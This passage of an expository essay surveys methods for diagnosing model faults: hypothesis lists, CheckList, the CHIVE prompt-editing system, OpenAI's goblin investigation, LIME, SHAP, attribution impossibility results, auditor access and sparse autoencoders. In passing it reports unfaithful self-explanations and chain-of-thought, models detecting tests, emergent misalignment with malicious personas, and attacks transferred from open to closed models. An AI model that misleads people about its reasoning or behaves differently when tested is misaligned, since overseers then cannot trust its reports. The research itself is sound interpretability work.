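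*RESKILL* (2026) automates a similar process for AI agents that follow editable written skills. After a failed run, such as one in which an agent keeps examining a mug and never picks it up, a language model proposes several hypotheses about the cause and possible changes to the skills. The system assigns each hypothesis a weight, picks the change that addresses the hypotheses with the greatest combined weight, and runs the task again. If the agent fails again, the system updates the weights based on the new failure. The process stops as soon as a change works, and since one change can address several hypotheses, a successful repair may not reveal which of them was right.

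### When the true cause is not on the list

Suppose the real cause is a fifth one: the server stores its answers and returns the old answer whenever it receives the same photograph again. An earlier, worse network produced the stored answers, and the current network is fine. When the developer pastes in a sky, she creates a new file, so the server runs the current network and returns "bird". Her calculation then gives a probability of 0.86 that the background is the cause. She could spend weeks collecting photographs of birds on lawns and retraining, and the server would still return "dog" for the original sparrow.

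A control would have exposed the mistake. She could have cut out the sparrow and pasted it back onto its own lawn, which involves the same editing but leaves the background alone. Suppose this had a 0.05 chance of removing the error under each of the four listed causes, and the error disappeared. Bayes' rule would leave every probability unchanged, including the background's 0.86, because the result was equally unlikely under all four causes. The only warning would be the total she divides by, 0.05, which means the result had a 1 in 20 chance under her whole list.

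*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives a more extreme example. A food inspector assumes that 1 percent of dishes are infected with salmonella in a careful kitchen and 20 percent in a careless one. She tests five dishes, and all five are positive. That result is 3.2 million times as likely in a careless kitchen as in a careful one, but even a careless kitchen would produce it only once in 3,125 visits, so the inspector begins to wonder whether her test strips are contaminated.

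One response is to add "something else" to the list. The statistician Leonard Savage recommended this in an exchange from 1962 that *G.A. Barnard* (2017) reprints. George Barnard replied by asking for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else". Nobody can say, and the developer has the same problem. If she reserves 0.1 for unlisted causes and scales down the others, the probability that the background is the cause after the successful sky test is between 0.68 and 0.86, depending on how likely the error was to disappear if the cause was unlisted. She can't narrow that range without saying what the unlisted cause might be.

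Dennis Lindley, who also took part, thought Barnard's point was a distraction. He took the probabilities to be conditional on nothing new turning up, and if somebody has a brilliant new idea tomorrow, "of course we bring it in". Wenmackers and Romeijn propose that the new hypothesis take its probability from "something else", while the ratios among the old hypotheses stay the same. A developer who later thinks of the stored answers therefore doesn't have to redo her comparison of labels with weights. Lindley seems right that the probabilities are conditional, but that is little help to a developer about to spend weeks on a repair, because her 0.86 holds only if the cause is one of the four she considered.

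### Where the list comes from

Developers usually list only a few hypotheses about a defect. In *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid*, Alaboudi and LaToza (2020) gave 20 developers three small web programs, each with a single defect, and asked them to write down their hypotheses as they worked. The median was two hypotheses per defect, and only 39 percent of the hypotheses were correct. When the developers had seen only the program's behaviour and not its code, 11 percent were correct. Those who had the right hypothesis by the time they had read the code were five times as likely to fix the defect.

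Some participants received either two suggested locations in the code or two suggested hypotheses. In each pair, the first suggestion was wrong and the second was right. The locations made no significant difference, while the hypotheses made developers six times more likely to succeed. The hypotheses came with instructions for testing them, and the programs had fewer than 50 lines, so the effect might be smaller in a real product. Still, the result suggests that feature attributions may be of limited help in debugging, because they also show people where to look without telling them what is wrong.

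For language models, somebody can write much of the list in advance, because many tasks demand the same basic skills. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method that prompts testers to consider skills such as handling negation, names, typing errors and the order of events. For each skill, the tester writes up to three kinds of test:

- A **minimum functionality test** uses simple examples with known answers. For a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative, a template such as "I didn't love the food" can produce hundreds of examples by swapping the verb and the noun.
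- An **invariance test** makes an edit that should not change the answer, such as replacing one city with another in a complaint about an airline.
- A **directional expectation test** makes an edit that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame." to a message should not make its score more positive.

In late 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial sentiment models from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The three models failed on 90 to 100 percent of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". Current language models are far better, but the result shows that testing a specific suspicion can reveal a fault that ordinary testing misses. Microsoft's team already had its own tests for negation, but still found many unknown bugs in a five-hour session with CheckList, the testing method developed by Ribeiro and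 colleagues.

A small experiment suggests that the list of skills helped most. Eighteen people spent two hours looking for faults in a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without help found an average of 2.2 bugs they considered worth fixing, compared with 5.5 for those who received short descriptions of the skills. Adding the templates raised the average only to 6.2. Each group had just six people, but the result fits well with what Alaboudi and LaToza found.

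CheckList tests hypotheses about what a model can't do, but it doesn't identify the cause. A failure on negation, for example, could come from wrong labels or from a lack of negated sentences in the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues say that the method can't be used directly on labelling errors or mix-ups between dataset versions.

### Counterfactual experiments by the thousand

A language model can now supply the guesses and run the experiments as well. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) describe CHIVE, a system that investigates odd answers by editing the prompts that produced them. They published it in August 2026, partly as a way to test tools that read activations. CHIVE works in four steps:

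1. **Sample.** The system runs the model under study on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 answers to each.
2. **Screen.** A second model reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour. It then writes a yes/no question that identifies the behaviour in a single answer, and this question stays fixed for the rest of the investigation.
3. **Investigate.** An agent proposes causes and tests them by editing the prompt, usually 10 to 15 times. It collects 30 new answers after each edit, and a separate model applies the fixed question to them.
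4. **Verify.** A judge checks whether each edit changed what the agent meant to change and whether the results support its explanation.

One investigation concerned Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. A user had asked it to explain a script of about 50 lines that contained a function, randomNum, with parameters max and min. The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, for instance as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b and changed nothing else, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers.

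That drop is much too large to be chance. With 30 answers per version, sampling noise alone can easily make two rates near 50 percent differ by 13 percentage points, but this difference is 83 points. The agent also tested whether any new names would have had the same effect, for example by making the model read more carefully. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. So the meaning of the names matters, and Gemma apparently relies on it instead of working through the arithmetic.

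A complete investigation costs about $1.90 in fees for the investigating model, plus the cost of running the model under study. At that price, a company could look into thousands of complaints. But CHIVE only investigates behaviour that appears in at least 30 percent of answers to a prompt, because rarer behaviour would need larger samples. It would therefore miss the once-in-10,000 failures that brute-force testers worry about.

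Karvonen and colleagues trust the measured effects of the edits more than the agent's explanations of them, many of which they expect to be partly wrong. Even a correct explanation only identifies what in the prompt causes the behavior. A user who learns that parameter names mislead Gemma can rename them, but Google would still not know why the names have so much influence. The reason may be that most functions in the training data with parameters called max and min do return values between the two, but editing prompts can't show whether this is true.

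Karvonen and colleagues also tested how often a model can guess the right cause. They took four puzzling behaviours from an earlier paper that three of them had helped to write. That paper had explained each behaviour using a tool that reads activations. In one case, a model answered English prompts in Russian because its training data paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two Claude models that had finished training before the explanations were published. They asked each model for five hypotheses per behaviour and repeated the request ten times. For every model and behaviour, the published cause was among the first three hypotheses in at least 60 percent of attempts.

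They expect that a leading model will rarely need more than 10 to 100 guesses to get roughly the right cause. Four cases are weak evidence for this, and whoever wrote the descriptions already knew the answers. If it is true, though, a missing cause is a much less serious problem than the stored-answers example suggests, and the difficult part is testing the guesses. For example, anyone might guess that faulty training data caused the Russian answers, but checking that requires access to the data.

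### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI had access to its own data when it investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins. The investigators reached their diagnosis by comparing records, with a new suspicion about the cause at each stage. The account OpenAI published in April 2026 doesn't describe any reading of activations.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include those words in the check. The team found that the use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. Nobody was especially alarmed, and the team didn't look into it further until there was a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

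The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. This made it unlikely that the model had just picked up an internet fashion, because the mentions should then have been spread fairly evenly across ChatGPT.

The personality's system prompt partly explained this, since it called for "playful use of language". But mentions of goblins had been increasing from one model to the next, and the investigators suspected that training was amplifying them. If so, some reward should have favoured creature words. They used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy style stood out because it favoured the outputs with creature words in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

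This did not explain why goblins also appeared in conversations without the Nerdy personality. The investigators suspected that the habit had spread, so they tracked mentions during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, although the reward applied only with the prompt. OpenAI thinks a feedback loop contributed, in which outputs with creature words became examples for later training and strengthened the habit. A search of the examples used to train GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

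The diagnosis is persuasive, mainly because each suspicion led to a prediction that could have failed. The evidence for the reward is stronger than the evidence for the spread, because the two rates would also have risen together if something else in training had favoured goblins everywhere. The direct test would be to retrain the model with only that reward removed and count the goblins. This would be expensive for a model of that size, and OpenAI doesn't describe doing it. It also doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the differences in reward.

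OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins, and it filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the investigators found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, as one would expect if the habit was already in the weights. OpenAI employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress them. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both began training before the changes to training were made, so neither model's behaviour is evidence of whether those changes worked.

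Outsiders noticed that instruction and started guessing. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post from before OpenAI published its explanation, collects some of their theories. The writer Scott Alexander suggested that a few of the people who rate answers for training had been fond of goblins, and that training had exaggerated their taste, which was close to the correct explanation. The post also reports about an hour of tests on five GPT models. When asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" ten times out of ten. A question about fantasy and adventure produced two mentions of goblins in 100 answers. The post treats these results as evidence against a training artefact, since such an artefact ought to have shown up.

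The prediction was mistaken because OpenAI's reward had favoured creatures in playful metaphors, which gave little reason to expect goblins in a one-word answer about animals. The samples were also small. If 1 answer in 100 contains a goblin, ten answers will contain none 90 percent of the time. A better set of questions might have detected the habit, and the chatbot comparison site LM Arena had charted its rise in the site's own traffic. But the diagnosis depended on dividing ChatGPT's responses by personality, comparing reward scores and searching the training data, which nobody outside OpenAI could do.

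Outsiders can still test the general mechanism on their own models. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to say "goblin" under one system prompt, then counted goblins under others. The habit spread widely when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", but it mostly didn't spread with some other training prompts. They repeated this with 15 prompts and four habits, including flattery and reward hacking. Before each training run, they compared the model's activations under the training prompt with those under no system prompt. The more similar the activations were, the further the habit tended to spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in another.

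So a habit can spread from one persona to the rest, as OpenAI supposed. But Zhao and colleagues used examples to teach their models the goblin habit, whereas OpenAI's models learned it from a reward. To check whether the same pattern explains the original goblins, someone would have to measure how close the Nerdy prompt was to the default inside OpenAI's own models.

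## The case for explanations built from queries alone

A developer can only test a cause that somebody has thought of. Some explanation methods are designed to avoid this limitation without looking inside the model. They hide parts of an input in many combinations, query the model with each version, and score every part by how much it affected the output, whether or not anyone suspected it.

### LIME

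*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), one of the best-known methods of this kind. In *Model-Agnostic Explanations and Evaluation of Machine Learning* (2018), Ribeiro traces his interest in the subject to an internship at Google, where he struggled to work out why his model wasn't working.

To explain a classifier's answer for one photograph, LIME takes these steps:

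1. It divides the photograph into regions of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. It makes thousands of variants by greying out randomly chosen regions.
3. It queries the model with each variant and records the output, such as the probability of "bird".
4. It gives each variant a weight, which is larger the more the variant resembles the original.
5. It fits a linear formula to the outputs, in which every visible region adds a fixed amount. These amounts are the scores.

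For text, the method removes words instead of regions. The fitted formula g is the one that minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here z is a variant, z′ is a list of ones and zeros marking which regions are visible in it, and f(z) is the model's output. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D from the original grows, at a rate set by σ. The term Ω(g) penalises complicated formulas. In practice it limits the formula to a fixed number of regions, such as ten, so that a person can read it.

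A network as a whole is far from linear, but LIME assumes only that it is roughly linear close to the input being explained, much as a short piece of a curve is nearly straight. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on product reviews, using models simple enough that they knew which words each model used, at most ten per review. LIME found more than 90 percent of those words. With 5,000 variants of the input, explaining one answer from a forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one from a large image network took about ten minutes.

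### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed a related method called SHAP. It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In this case the players are the parts of the input, or features, and the payoff is the model's output. Start with every feature hidden and reveal them one at a time, crediting each with the change it makes when it appears. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

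φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every group S of features that excludes feature i. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Suppose a photograph of a flying bird has three regions, and a classifier's output for "bird" is

0.1 + 0.6 × sky + 0.1 × wings + 0.1 × sky × beak

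where each name stands for 1 if the region is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The developer doesn't know this formula, but she can query all eight combinations:

| Visible regions | Output |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.1 |
| Beak | 0.1 |
| Wings | 0.2 |
| Wings, beak | 0.2 |
| Sky | 0.7 |
| Sky, beak | 0.8 |
| Sky, wings | 0.8 |
| Sky, wings, beak | 0.9 |

The beak adds 0.1 if the sky is already visible and nothing otherwise. The sky comes before the beak in half of the orders, so the beak's value is 0.05. The sky always adds 0.6, plus another 0.1 in the half of the orders where the beak comes first, so its value is 0.65. The wings always add 0.1. The three values sum to 0.8, the difference between the output for the whole photograph and the output with everything hidden.

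Fifty regions would need 2^50 queries, or about 10^15. At a thousand queries a second, that would take roughly 36,000 years, so in practice the values have to be estimated from a sample. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) describes the natural method, averaging over a few randomly chosen orders. It also reports that fitting a formula gives much more accurate estimates when the model is far from linear.

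Lundberg and Lee's version of that idea, KernelSHAP, fits a linear formula as LIME does but weights the variants differently. With M regions, of which k are visible in a variant, the weight is

π = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k regions out of M. The weight is infinite when everything or nothing is visible, which forces the formula to match the model exactly in those two cases. Lundberg and Lee proved that a fit to all the variants with these weights gives the Shapley values. With fifty regions, the variants that show a single region have about 13 times as much weight in total as those that show 25, so a limited number of queries is best spent on photographs that are nearly empty or nearly complete.

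LIME's weights don't have this guarantee. If each hidden region halves a variant's weight in the bird example, LIME's scores are 0.667 for the sky, 0.100 for the wings and 0.067 for the beak. The ranking is the same, but the fitted formula gives 0.889 for the whole photograph instead of 0.9. Lundberg and Lee argue for Shapley values on the ground that they are the only scores of this additive kind with all three of these properties: the scores add up to the model's output, absent features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes to rely on it more.

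### Causes nobody named in advance

These methods work on a decision forest, a neural network or a commercial service that returns only scores. An outsider can therefore use them, and a developer can compare two different kinds of model with the same tool. Unlike delta debugging, they don't need a failing input. In the example, the classifier labels the flying bird correctly, but the scores still show that it relies mostly on the sky.

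Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to predict the diagnosis. Accuracy looks excellent, and few developers would think to test the ID. But an explanation that lists the ID among the main reasons for a diagnosis makes the fault obvious.

A classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity had a similar fault. It classified 94 percent of held-out posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. On a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy was only 57.3 percent. In an earlier study of the same dataset, people had looked through many of a classifier's mistakes without noticing the problem.

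In the best-known demonstration from 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight of the predictions were correct, but the classifier had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations of the same ten predictions.

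| | Before explanations | After explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the study had no control group that only looked at the photographs again. Almost half the students had already thought of the snow, and the two mistakes had been chosen to reveal it. Later controlled studies of whether people find bugs this way gave more mixed results.

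### Many trials and an assumed form

Suppose a fraud detector outputs 1 (a warning) if an order has a foreign card or a foreign delivery address, but not both. A fraudulent order with both gets a 0, and so does the baseline, an order with neither. If the card is revealed first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and the address then lowers it back to 0. If the address is revealed first, it raises the output and the card lowers it. Each feature therefore has a Shapley value of (1 − 1)/2 = 0. A developer who wants to know why the model missed the fraud would see two zeros, although the two features together determine the output.

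The four queries behind these scores returned 0, 1, 1 and 0, which is all the information she needs. The method loses that information when it reduces the outputs to one number per feature, and more queries wouldn't recover it. A different form of explanation could preserve it, such as the anchors that Ribeiro's dissertation also describes. An anchor states a sufficient condition for an answer, for example "foreign card and foreign address, so no warning".

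*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats KernelSHAP as a combination of three choices: a simple type of model, a way of perturbing the input, and a measure of error. Such methods combine the many trials of brute-force debugging with an assumption about the model's form, so they have the limits of both.

The trials are a sample, so two runs of LIME on the same photograph can give different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this kind of uncertainty. The variants may also be unlike any input the model will receive in use. To save computation, SHAP usually fills in hidden features as if they were independent of the visible ones, which could put a flying bird in the middle of a bamboo forest. The model's output for such a picture may reveal little about its output for real photographs of birds.

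The assumed form also limits which causes an explanation can show. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro". Greying out regions can't reveal this, because the tone isn't in any one region. Similarly, if the server cropped out a sparrow near the bottom edge of a photograph, the sparrow's regions would score zero, just as they would if the network received them but didn't use them.

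A developer can at least check how well the formula fits. In the fraud example, the formula predicts 0 for all four kinds of order and is wrong about two. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users an estimate of the fit along with the scores.

### An impossibility theorem

When the sky gets a high score, concluding that changing the sky would change the answer may be no better than guessing. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024).

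The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which needs the model's gradients, have both properties, but LIME isn't complete.

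Suppose a developer wants to know whether the output rises or falls when she slightly increases one feature, and she has only the scores to go on. Let her sensitivity be the chance that she recognises a falling output and her specificity the chance that she recognises a rising one, each for the least favourable model. The theorem says that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 on both measures, so no rule for interpreting the scores is guaranteed to do better than chance. This holds for any family of models rich enough to include piecewise linear functions, such as ordinary neural networks, as long as the baseline includes values some distance from the input.

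A model with a single feature shows why. Suppose the feature is the brightness of the sky, the baseline is 0 and the photograph has a brightness of 0.8. Completeness alone fixes the score at f(0.8) − f(0). Two networks might both output 0.2 at the baseline and 0.7 for the photograph, so both score 0.5. But the first network's output could still be rising at a brightness of 0.8, while the second's peaked at 0.6 and is falling. The developer wants to know how the output responds to small changes in the photograph's brightness, which the score can't show because it compares the photograph with a distant baseline.

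People draw such conclusions in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that the corresponding eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival. The fraud detector shows how that inference can be wrong.

A theorem about the worst-case model might not matter for models that people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each and used each method's scores to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing almost everywhere. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. In the image experiments, however, they scored single pixels,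 while someone debugging a model would normally look at whole regions, which probably affect the output more clearly.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions if the features are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

The theorem does not cover every case. Most attribution methods are accurate for linear models, and gradients are reliable for very small changes. Direct queries also work if there is a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose the output never changes by more than the feature does, and a developer wants to know whether moving one feature by up to 5 percent has no effect or can shift the output by at least 1 percent. She tries n random values in that range. If the feature can shift the output that much, her chance of detecting it is at least 1 − 0.6^n, according to a formula that Bilodeau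 and colleagues derive. That is 92 percent after five queries, and she never raises a false alarm. For ten features that change together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, she would need about 20,000 queries.

The developer can still use the scores to choose what to test. If the sky gets a misleadingly high score, she wastes one experiment on it. A misleading zero is more harmful, because she may never run the experiment that would have found the cause.

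### Asking a language model to explain itself

Someone debugging a chatbot can instead ask it why it gave an answer. This also needs only queries, and the explanation isn't limited to a list of regions or a linear formula. But the reply is another output of the model, and it isn't guaranteed to describe the computation that produced the original answer.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude was asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Its activations showed two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and one that computed the last digit. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from texts written by people but had to develop its own method of doing it. A developer who believed the explanation might look for a fault in a carrying step that doesn't exist.

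The reasoning that many models write before they answer can be wrong in the same way. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts. Models trained to reason at length did better but still weren't fully faithful. Karvonen and colleagues, who built the CHIVE system for editing prompts, give an example from the small open model Qwen3-8B. A user asked it to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. When the show was moved to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 answers.

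*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model can explain the same answer differently from one run to the next, and that asking for an explanation can make answers worse.

There is also evidence that these explanations are useful on average. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar questions. A model might say whether a patient had heart disease and explain its answer. Other models then predicted what it would say about a second patient who differed in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure of success was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

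(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 percent, for example, the result is 0.3. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37.

Most of this benefit didn't depend on the model explaining itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced the model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, about nine-tenths of the improvement remained. Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the second answer wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation was a principle against taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men.

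Developers can also train models to explain themselves better. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that inserts something into a prompt and rewards the model for mentioning it only if it changed the model's decision. This improves on rewarding explanations for sounding good, but it checks only the factors trainers insert.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models often can't explain themselves until they are trained to, and that a trained model explains its own computations more accurately than other models trained to explain them. This supports what *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls the privileged access hypothesis, that a model can draw on information about itself that its behaviour doesn't reveal. But that survey also cites a study in which models predicted the randomness setting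 used for their own outputs no better than the setting used for other models' outputs.

Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on tens of thousands of results from CHIVE. Each training example showed the model one of its own conversations and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would have changed its behaviour. The skill carried over to a kind of question absent from the training data. In one test, users described a moral dispute from Reddit and added their own opinion, and the model had to say whether its verdict would have been different without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said yes. After training, it said yes in 82 percent of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict and in 9 percent of those where it hadn't. A much larger Qwen model improved far less, going from saying yes in 0 percent of the cases where the opinion mattered to 11 percent.

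The trained models apparently didn't use introspection to predict their own behaviour. When Karvonen and colleagues trained a Llama model on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the same was true with the roles reversed. Both trained Qwen models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training and only read the conversations.

A developer who already has an edit in mind can run it instead of asking for a prediction, so open-ended explanations would be more useful for debugging. Training on such explanations gave mixed results. The explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits but misled the strongest ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues think their results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because their own tests covered odd behaviour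 in open-ended conversations, while the earlier ones covered classification decisions based on tables of data.

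## The case for inspecting the model's internals

Someone with white-box access can look at a model's computation instead of relying on the model's explanation of its own answer. She may find evidence of a cause she hadn't thought to test.

Inspection might also distinguish between causes that produce the same output. For example, a chatbot that misreports a number could be ignoring its source or deliberately misleading the user. A model can also represent things that never appear in its answers, such as signs that a conversation is a test. Most of the published evidence for these claims comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose staff can inspect their own models' internals.

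### Access for outside auditors

Outside auditors usually can't inspect a model's internals, and Casper and colleagues argue that this makes their audits much weaker. An auditor who can only send queries can't examine the parts of a system separately, for instance to see whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter in front of it.

Access to gradients also makes it easier to find failures. An auditor searching for an image that fools a classifier can use gradients to compute in one pass how a small change to each pixel would affect the answer. Without gradients, the auditor could change one number at a time, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, each of which would need its own query. Cleverer methods need fewer queries, but they still estimate what the developer can calculate. Casper and colleagues add that attackers found several of the most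 effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running white-box searches on open models and then trying the results on the closed ones.

An auditor who can fine-tune a model can also look for dormant abilities. A model may refuse to give dangerous instructions even though its parameters still contain the knowledge, and fine-tuning it on a few harmful examples can be enough to make it give them.

To keep the weights from leaking, Casper and colleagues propose that auditors either run their tools through an interface that keeps the parameters on the developer's servers or work in a secure room on site. On-site inspection has a precedent in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. An auditor using the interface could still reconstruct the parameters from some combinations of activations and weights, so someone would have to review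 unusual requests.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is more cautious. It treats queries as the minimum for an informative audit, notes that they carry less risk than deeper access, and asks when auditors need more. Later papers try to answer that question. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) proposes starting deeper access with high-stakes uses and the most advanced models. Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access, from queries with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. They also note that the European Union's code of practice asks signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, a term that is open to interpretation.

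Casper and colleagues seem right that querying a model cannot answer some important questions, but the value of wider access depends on the tools for interpreting what it reveals.

### Estimating what a component does

To test one component of a network directly, researchers remove it by replacing its activation with a baseline, such as its average over many inputs, and run the model again. Testing millions of components this way would take millions of runs for a single output. Gradient attribution estimates the effects of all the components from one run of the model and one backward pass that computes the gradients.

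Let L be the loss on the output under study, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. Let a be the component's activation, ā its baseline, and g the gradient of L with respect to a. Then

change in L if the component is removed ≈ −g × (a − ā)

Suppose one component of the bird classifier responds to sky. For a photograph of a flying bird, its activation is 4, its average is 1, and the gradient is −0.2. Replacing the activation with its average would raise the loss by an estimated 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which would cut the probability of "bird" from 0.9 to about 0.49. A second component responds to wings. Its gradient is larger in size, at −0.3, but its activation is 1.1 and its average is 1, so its score is only 0.03. The sky component therefore contributed more to this answer, although changing the wing component by the same amount could affect the answer more.

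The formula assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant between the activation and the baseline. If the output stops changing once the sky component passes 3, the gradient at 4 is zero and so is the score, even though removing the component would change the output. Researchers can average the gradient over several points between the baseline and the activation, which is more accurate but takes more computation.

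### Components that people can read

Real networks rarely contain a tidy sky component. A single activation usually responds to many unrelated things, and a single concept is spread over many activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to break activations into more readable pieces. It turns the activations **a** at one layer into a much longer list of numbers z₁, z₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original:

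**a** ≈ **b** + z₁**d**₁ + z₂**d**₂ + …

Each **d** is a fixed direction, meaning a pattern across all the activations in the layer, and **b** is a constant. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping most of the z's, which are called latents, at zero. Because only a few latents can be active at once, each one tends to correspond to a recurring kind of content.

Researchers label a latent by reading the texts that activate it most and listing the words its direction makes more probable. These labels are guesses. Researchers can test them by steering, which means adding the latent's direction to the model's activations and seeing how the model's answers change.

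In *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, OpenAI used an SAE with 2 million latents for GPT-4o to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on bad advice about one narrow topic makes it malicious on unrelated topics. Earlier work had found latents for malicious personas that became more active after such fine-tuning. The latent whose activation fell the most is normally strongest where the assistant's reply begins. When the researchers steered the misaligned models with that latent, fewer than 1 percent of answers were misaligned. The fine-tuning had apparently weakened the ordinary assistant persona as well as strengthening malicious ones, which would have been hard to guess from the answers alone.

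### One latent and two faults

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning requires both versions, and the latents that changed most may not be the ones that caused the fault. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (December 2025), Dupre la Tour and Mossing described a method that needs only the faulty model. They chose prompts that the model sometimes answered well and sometimes badly, and paired a bad answer with a good one to the same prompt. They used gradient attribution to estimate how much each latent had contributed to each answer. They then took the difference between the two estimates within each pair and averaged these differences, which largely cancelled out whatever the two answers had in common.

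They tried this on two models. One had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information, and supplied 35 pairs. The other sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, and supplied 148 pairs. For each model, they took the 100 latents with the highest scores, steered the model with each one separately, and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. More of these latents changed the behaviour than in a comparison set of the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the faulty model and a sound one.

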